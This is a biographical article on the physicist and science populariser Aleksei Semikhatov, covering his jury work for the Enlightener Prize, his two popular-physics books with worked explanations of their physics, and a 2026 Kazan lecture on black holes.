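Much less is on record about his other public work. Cool Connections lists him as presenter of «Вопрос науки» ("The Question of Science") on the Russian television channel Наука ("Science"), and Startup Village still called him its host in 2025. Both give only a one-line credit, and the programme's format and dates are unconfirmed. In November 2024 he appeared in a session on why scientists need popular science, at a congress of young scientists in the Sirius territory. The caption to Nikolskiy's photograph *4th Young Scientists Congress 2024. Why Do Scientists Need Popular Science* (2024) describes him as a populariser and "anchor". It also names him as head of the Lebedev Institute's Laboratory of the Theory of Fundamental Interactions. This is a second source for that title, but neither source is from the institute itself.

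A Zimin Foundation press release, *Enlightenment Prizes* (2019), names Semikhatov as scientific curator of the Polytechnic Museum, Moscow's museum of science and technology, in November 2019. Cool Connections gives the same title. When he took up the post, whether he still holds it and what it involves are unconfirmed.

Only Cool Connections reports that he won the award «За верность науке» ("For Fidelity to Science"), and it gives neither the year nor the category. He cannot have won it before 2015, when the award began. According to the organisers' page, *XII Всероссийская премия «За верность науке»*, the award honours science communication and work that raises the prestige of scientists and engineers.

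### The Prosvetitel jury

The Prosvetitel (Enlightener) Prize is for popular-science books written in Russian, so his translations would not have qualified. Dmitry Zimin, founder of the telecommunications company VimpelCom, set it up in 2008 with his Dynasty Foundation. According to the Enlightener Prize's *About the Prizes Group*, its aim is to support scientists, journalists and translators who can present new research accessibly. Dynasty closed in 2015 after the Russian authorities declared it a "foreign agent", and the Zimin Foundation has funded the prize since, as Meduza (2026) reports.

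Semikhatov chaired the jury in 2019, the prize's twelfth year. Cool Connections also calls him the jury's president but gives no dates, and 2019 is the only year a dated source confirms. The other jurors included the cognitive scientist Maria Falikman, the poet and Moscow politician Evgeny Bunimovich, and the art critic Dilshat Harman, who had won the humanities prize the year before. A separate jury under the journalist Anna Kachkayeva judged a new award for digital projects.

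More than 150 books enter each year, according to the Zimin Foundation's page *Enlightener Prize*. The organising committee, which the jury's chair does not lead, rejects about five in six, leaving a longlist of 25 divided between the humanities and the natural and exact sciences. The jury chooses a shortlist of eight and a winner in each category. In 2019 each winner received 700,000 roubles, then about $11,000.

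Jurors could, however, influence the earlier stage by nominating books. The Enlightener Prize's *Rules for entering the Competition in 2017* gave this right to jurors, Zimin, publishers, librarians, university professors, and the staff of state museums and Academy of Sciences institutes. Anyone nominating a book had to send two copies of the book or its manuscript.

The Enlightener Prize's *Books* page now has separate headings for translations and for PolitProsvet, a category for books on Russian politics. The 2026 PolitProsvet longlist includes Alexandra Prokopenko's study of why the Russian elite chose war. Semikhatov had presumably left the jury by 2022, when his own book, «Всё, что движется», was shortlisted.

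## The book "Everything That Moves" and the channel "Universe Plus"

«Всё, что движется» ("Everything That Moves") came out in 2022 from Alpina Non-Fiction, a Moscow publisher of popular science. The hardback has 627 pages and covers most of fundamental physics. ITMO.NEWS describes the book's eleven chapters as excursions into the universe.

The subtitle, «Прогулки по беспокойной Вселенной от космических орбит до квантовых полей», means "Walks through the restless universe from cosmic orbits to quantum fields". English translations of the adjective vary. The Enlightener Prize uses "troublesome" and ITMO.NEWS uses "turbulent". The Russian word comes from *pokoi*, which means "peace" in ordinary speech and "rest" in physics, and the physical meaning is the important one here. The blurb ends with the claim that the rules of our universe make rest impossible. The English version on the site of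 the Latvian bookseller kniga.lv, which lists the book as *Everything That Moves. Walking Through the Restless Universe*, translates this as "there can be no peace".

### Why motion

The fullest account of the book's plan is the Russian blurb on the website of Sovabooks, a Warsaw bookshop. The book starts with things that are easy to picture, such as a thrown stone, and works towards the equations of Einstein and Schrödinger. Motion links the topics because people learn how the universe works by watching things move and guessing the rules. When something moves unexpectedly, either there is something nobody has seen or the rules are wrong. The blurb's examples include Neptune, the invisible matter in galaxies and the accelerating expansion of the universe.

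The physics is standard, and a few cases show how far the idea reaches, however Semikhatov himself tells them. A stone thrown horizontally falls 4.9 metres in the first second. The Earth's surface curves down by the same amount over 7.9 kilometres. So if there were no air, a stone thrown at 7.9 kilometres per second would keep falling without ever getting closer to the ground, and it would be in orbit. For any circular orbit of radius $r$, Newton's law of gravity gives

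$$v^2=\frac{GM}{r},$$

where $M$ is the mass being orbited. Anyone who can measure the speed and the radius can therefore work out the mass, even if it is invisible.

In the 1840s Uranus was drifting away from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of Le Verrier's position. Mercury looked like the same problem. Its orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, and the pull of the other planets explains all but 43 arcseconds of the turning per century. Le Verrier again suggested an unseen planet, but this time there was none and the rule was wrong. In general relativity, the ellipse turns during each revolution by an angle

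$$\Delta\varphi=\frac{6\pi GM}{c^2a(1-e^2)},$$

where $a$ is half the ellipse's long axis and $e$ its eccentricity. For Mercury this is about $5.0\times10^{-7}$ radians. Mercury goes round the Sun 415 times in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

The explanation for motion in galaxies is less settled. Far outside most of a galaxy's visible matter, the enclosed mass $M$ should hardly grow with distance, so stars and gas four times as far out should move half as fast. But in many spiral galaxies, the speed barely changes. Most astronomers conclude that these galaxies contain a lot of hidden matter, while a minority prefer to change the law of gravity.

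According to its blurb, the book explains Einstein's and Schrödinger's equations, so it evidently contains some mathematics. The number of formulas is unconfirmed.

### Space travel, entropy and atoms

The book also considers whether people could cross the Galaxy. Under special relativity, the trip could be short enough for the travellers, but it would take an impractical amount of fuel. A ship that accelerated at the strength of Earth's gravity for half the journey and braked at the same rate for the other half would reach the centre of the Galaxy, 26,000 light years away, in about 20 years by its own clocks. Slightly more than 26,000 years would pass on Earth. But even with a perfect rocket, which converts all its fuel into light, each year of thrust multiplies the necessary starting mass by about 2.8. For a 20-year trip, the ship would need a starting mass of roughly 700,000 tonnes for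 every kilogram that arrives.

The chapters on heat deal with motion too small to see, and the blurb describes entropy as ignorance of that motion. In Boltzmann's formula $S=k\ln W$, $W$ is the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside, so a larger $W$ means that an observer knows less. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that can see individual molecules, seems to overcome this ignorance. In the simplest version, a box contains one molecule. Once the demon knows which half the molecule is in, it can slide in a partition and let the molecule push it, gaining up to $kT\ln2$ of work from heat alone. The second law of thermodynamics forbids an engine that does this repeatedly with no other effect. The usual answer is that the demon's memory now holds one bit, and erasing it to start again takes at least as much work as the demon gained.

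Atoms show most directly why nothing can be at rest. By the uncertainty principle, an electron confined within a distance $r$ has a momentum of at least roughly $\hbar/r$. Adding the energy of this motion to the electrical attraction of a hydrogen nucleus gives

$$E(r)\approx\frac{\hbar^2}{2mr^2}-\frac{e^2}{4\pi\varepsilon_0r}.$$

Shrinking the atom makes the attraction stronger, but the energy of motion grows faster. The total energy is lowest at $r=0.053$ nanometres, the accepted radius of a hydrogen atom. The exact agreement is partly luck, since the estimate of the momentum is rough. An electron sitting still on the nucleus would need $r=0$, where the energy would be infinite.

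### Prizes and reception

The book won Russia's national "Book of the Year – 2023" award in the non-fiction category, according to Alpina Publishing Group's *About the group*. Alpina Non-Fiction received the winner's diploma for preparing and publishing it. Startup Village also lists the award, but neither source names the awarding body.

Only ITMO.NEWS mentions a prize from the Russian Academy of Sciences, for "Best Popular Science Book About Scientists and Scientific Development", and it gives no year. That category would suit a biography or a history of science better than an overview of physics, so the English name may be a loose translation.

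Semikhatov's book was the only one about physics among the eight on the Enlightener Prize's 2022 shortlist. The others included Olga Filatova's book on killer whales and the third volume of Alexander Markov and Elena Naimark's *Human Evolution*. No source reports that Semikhatov won.

No independent review was found. The prizes suggest juries liked the book, but they don't show whether a reader without much physics can get through its 627 pages. Blurbs for his next book call this one a bestseller but give no sales figures.

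### A hundred years of things left unsaid

Alpina Non-Fiction published Semikhatov's next book, «Сто лет недосказанности», in 2024. The title means "a hundred years of leaving things unsaid" and refers to the century since the birth of quantum mechanics in the mid-1920s. The English version of *New books on physics and related sciences* (Aksenteva and Zakharova, 2024), a list compiled for the journal *Physics–Uspekhi*, translates it as "One Hundred Years of Withholding". The book has 25 essays and 372 pages, and the bookseller's page *A Hundred Years of Unspoken Words* lists a print run of 10,000. No later book by Semikhatov was found.

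It starts from the premise that quantum mechanics is the most accurate description of the world available but does not settle what quantum objects are doing or what reality is like. Semikhatov gave a short version of this in 2024 at JPoint, a conference for Java programmers. His abstract, on JPoint's page *Aleksei Semikhatov*, begins with the unexplained experiments of the early twentieth century, which forced physicists to give up visual pictures. Two abstract schemes followed, which "looked hostile to each other" but turned out to be mathematically equivalent.

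These were Werner Heisenberg's matrix mechanics (1925) and Erwin Schrödinger's wave mechanics (1926). In the first, position and momentum are infinite tables of numbers that satisfy $xp-px=i\hbar$. In the second, the state is a wave $\psi$, and momentum means differentiating it and multiplying by $-i\hbar$. The product rule then gives

$$-i\hbar\left(x\frac{d\psi}{dx}-\frac{d(x\psi)}{dx}\right)=i\hbar\,\psi,$$

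which is Heisenberg's relation again.

According to the abstract, the resulting theory also does not explain what happens in our three-dimensional space. Schrödinger's wave for one electron can still be pictured as spread out in a room, but for two electrons it depends on six coordinates, and for a hundred electrons on three hundred. In general, the electrons share a single wave rather than each having its own.

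According to the English blurb for *A Hundred Years of Unspoken Words* on kniga.lv, the book also covers how probabilities intervene in the way quantum systems change. Schrödinger's equation involves no chance. If an electron's spin is a combination of "up" and "down", the equation predicts that a measuring device will end up in a combination of two readings. Schrödinger's cat illustrates the same problem, with a cat in place of the device. In practice people see one reading, and a separate rule gives its probability. Under the many-worlds interpretation, the equation holds and both readings occur, in different branches of the world. Other interpretations keep a single outcome but have to add something, such as a physical collapse of the wave. The blurb mentions parallel universes among the "deeply philosophical conclusions" to which interpretations lead.

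The oddest question on the list is why quantum objects have to exist without some of their properties. Asher Peres and David Mermin found a short proof around 1990, though whether Semikhatov uses it is unconfirmed. Take two particles whose spins along the directions $x$, $y$ and $z$ always come out as $+1$ or $-1$ in suitable units. Write $X_1$ for the first particle's spin along $x$, and so on, and consider nine quantities, some of which are joint properties of the pair:

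$$\begin{matrix}X_1&X_2&X_1X_2\\Y_2&Y_1&Y_1Y_2\\X_1Y_2&Y_1X_2&Z_1Z_2\end{matrix}$$

An experimenter can measure all three quantities in any row or column together. Quantum mechanics predicts that the three results multiply to $+1$ in every row and in the first two columns, but to $-1$ in the last column. If all nine quantities had definite values beforehand, their product would be $+1$ when multiplied row by row and $-1$ when multiplied column by column, which is impossible. The only way to keep definite values is to let the value of one quantity depend on which others the experimenter measures with it.

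### YouTube and the Kazan lectures

Semikhatov reportedly founded and hosts «Вселенная Плюс» ("Universe Plus"), an online discussion channel. No dated source confirms this or the channel's starting date, guests, subjects or audience. He has worked on YouTube in some form, and his second documentary film there had just come out in June 2026, according to Zhamil Salimgareev (2026) of the news agency Tatar-inform, in *Тысяча казанцев послушала лекцию Семихатова о черных дырах в ИТ-парке*.

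An open-air lecture on black holes at an IT park in Kazan, the capital of Tatarstan, prompted that article. About 1,500 people registered, and about 1,000 came on a hot evening. The moderator introduced Semikhatov as the "headliner of Russian science". In the previous summer's series, he had spoken about how scientific knowledge works and how it fits the world.

The lecture explained how black holes come out of Einstein's equations, in particular from the exact solution that Karl Schwarzschild found for the space around a spherical mass:

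$$ds^2=-\left(1-\frac{r_s}{r}\right)c^2dt^2+\frac{dr^2}{1-r_s/r}+r^2d\Omega^2,\qquad r_s=\frac{2GM}{c^2}.$$

This formula gives the separation in space and time between two nearby events at a distance $r$ from the centre, where $d\Omega$ is the angle between them. It breaks down in two places. At the event horizon, $r=r_s$, the second term becomes infinite, but this is only a fault of the coordinates, like the meeting of all lines of longitude at the North Pole. A falling traveller crosses the horizon in a finite time by their own watch, although nothing that has crossed it can come back. At the singularity, $r=0$, the curvature itself becomes infinite, and no change of coordinates helps.

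The announcement also promised to explain why black holes are not "cosmic vacuum cleaners". The Sun's $r_s$ is only about three kilometres. If the Sun shrank to a black hole of the same mass, $M$ in the orbital formula would not change, so the Earth would stay in its present orbit.

Semikhatov told journalists that black holes are at the cutting edge of science because the best equations for the universe predict them and then "refute themselves" inside them. When Salimgareev asked whether such lectures are useful, he compared them to music, which he thinks is beneficial, but not because it makes him healthier. He thought the lectures were useful to anyone interested.

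"In my case, popularisation is displacing science," he acknowledged. This fits with the lack of any traceable research paper after 2015. He explained that the two require different ways of thinking. Speaking to the public means dividing one's thoughts into pieces that people can absorb, while research leaves no time for that because the problem is to find any path at all.
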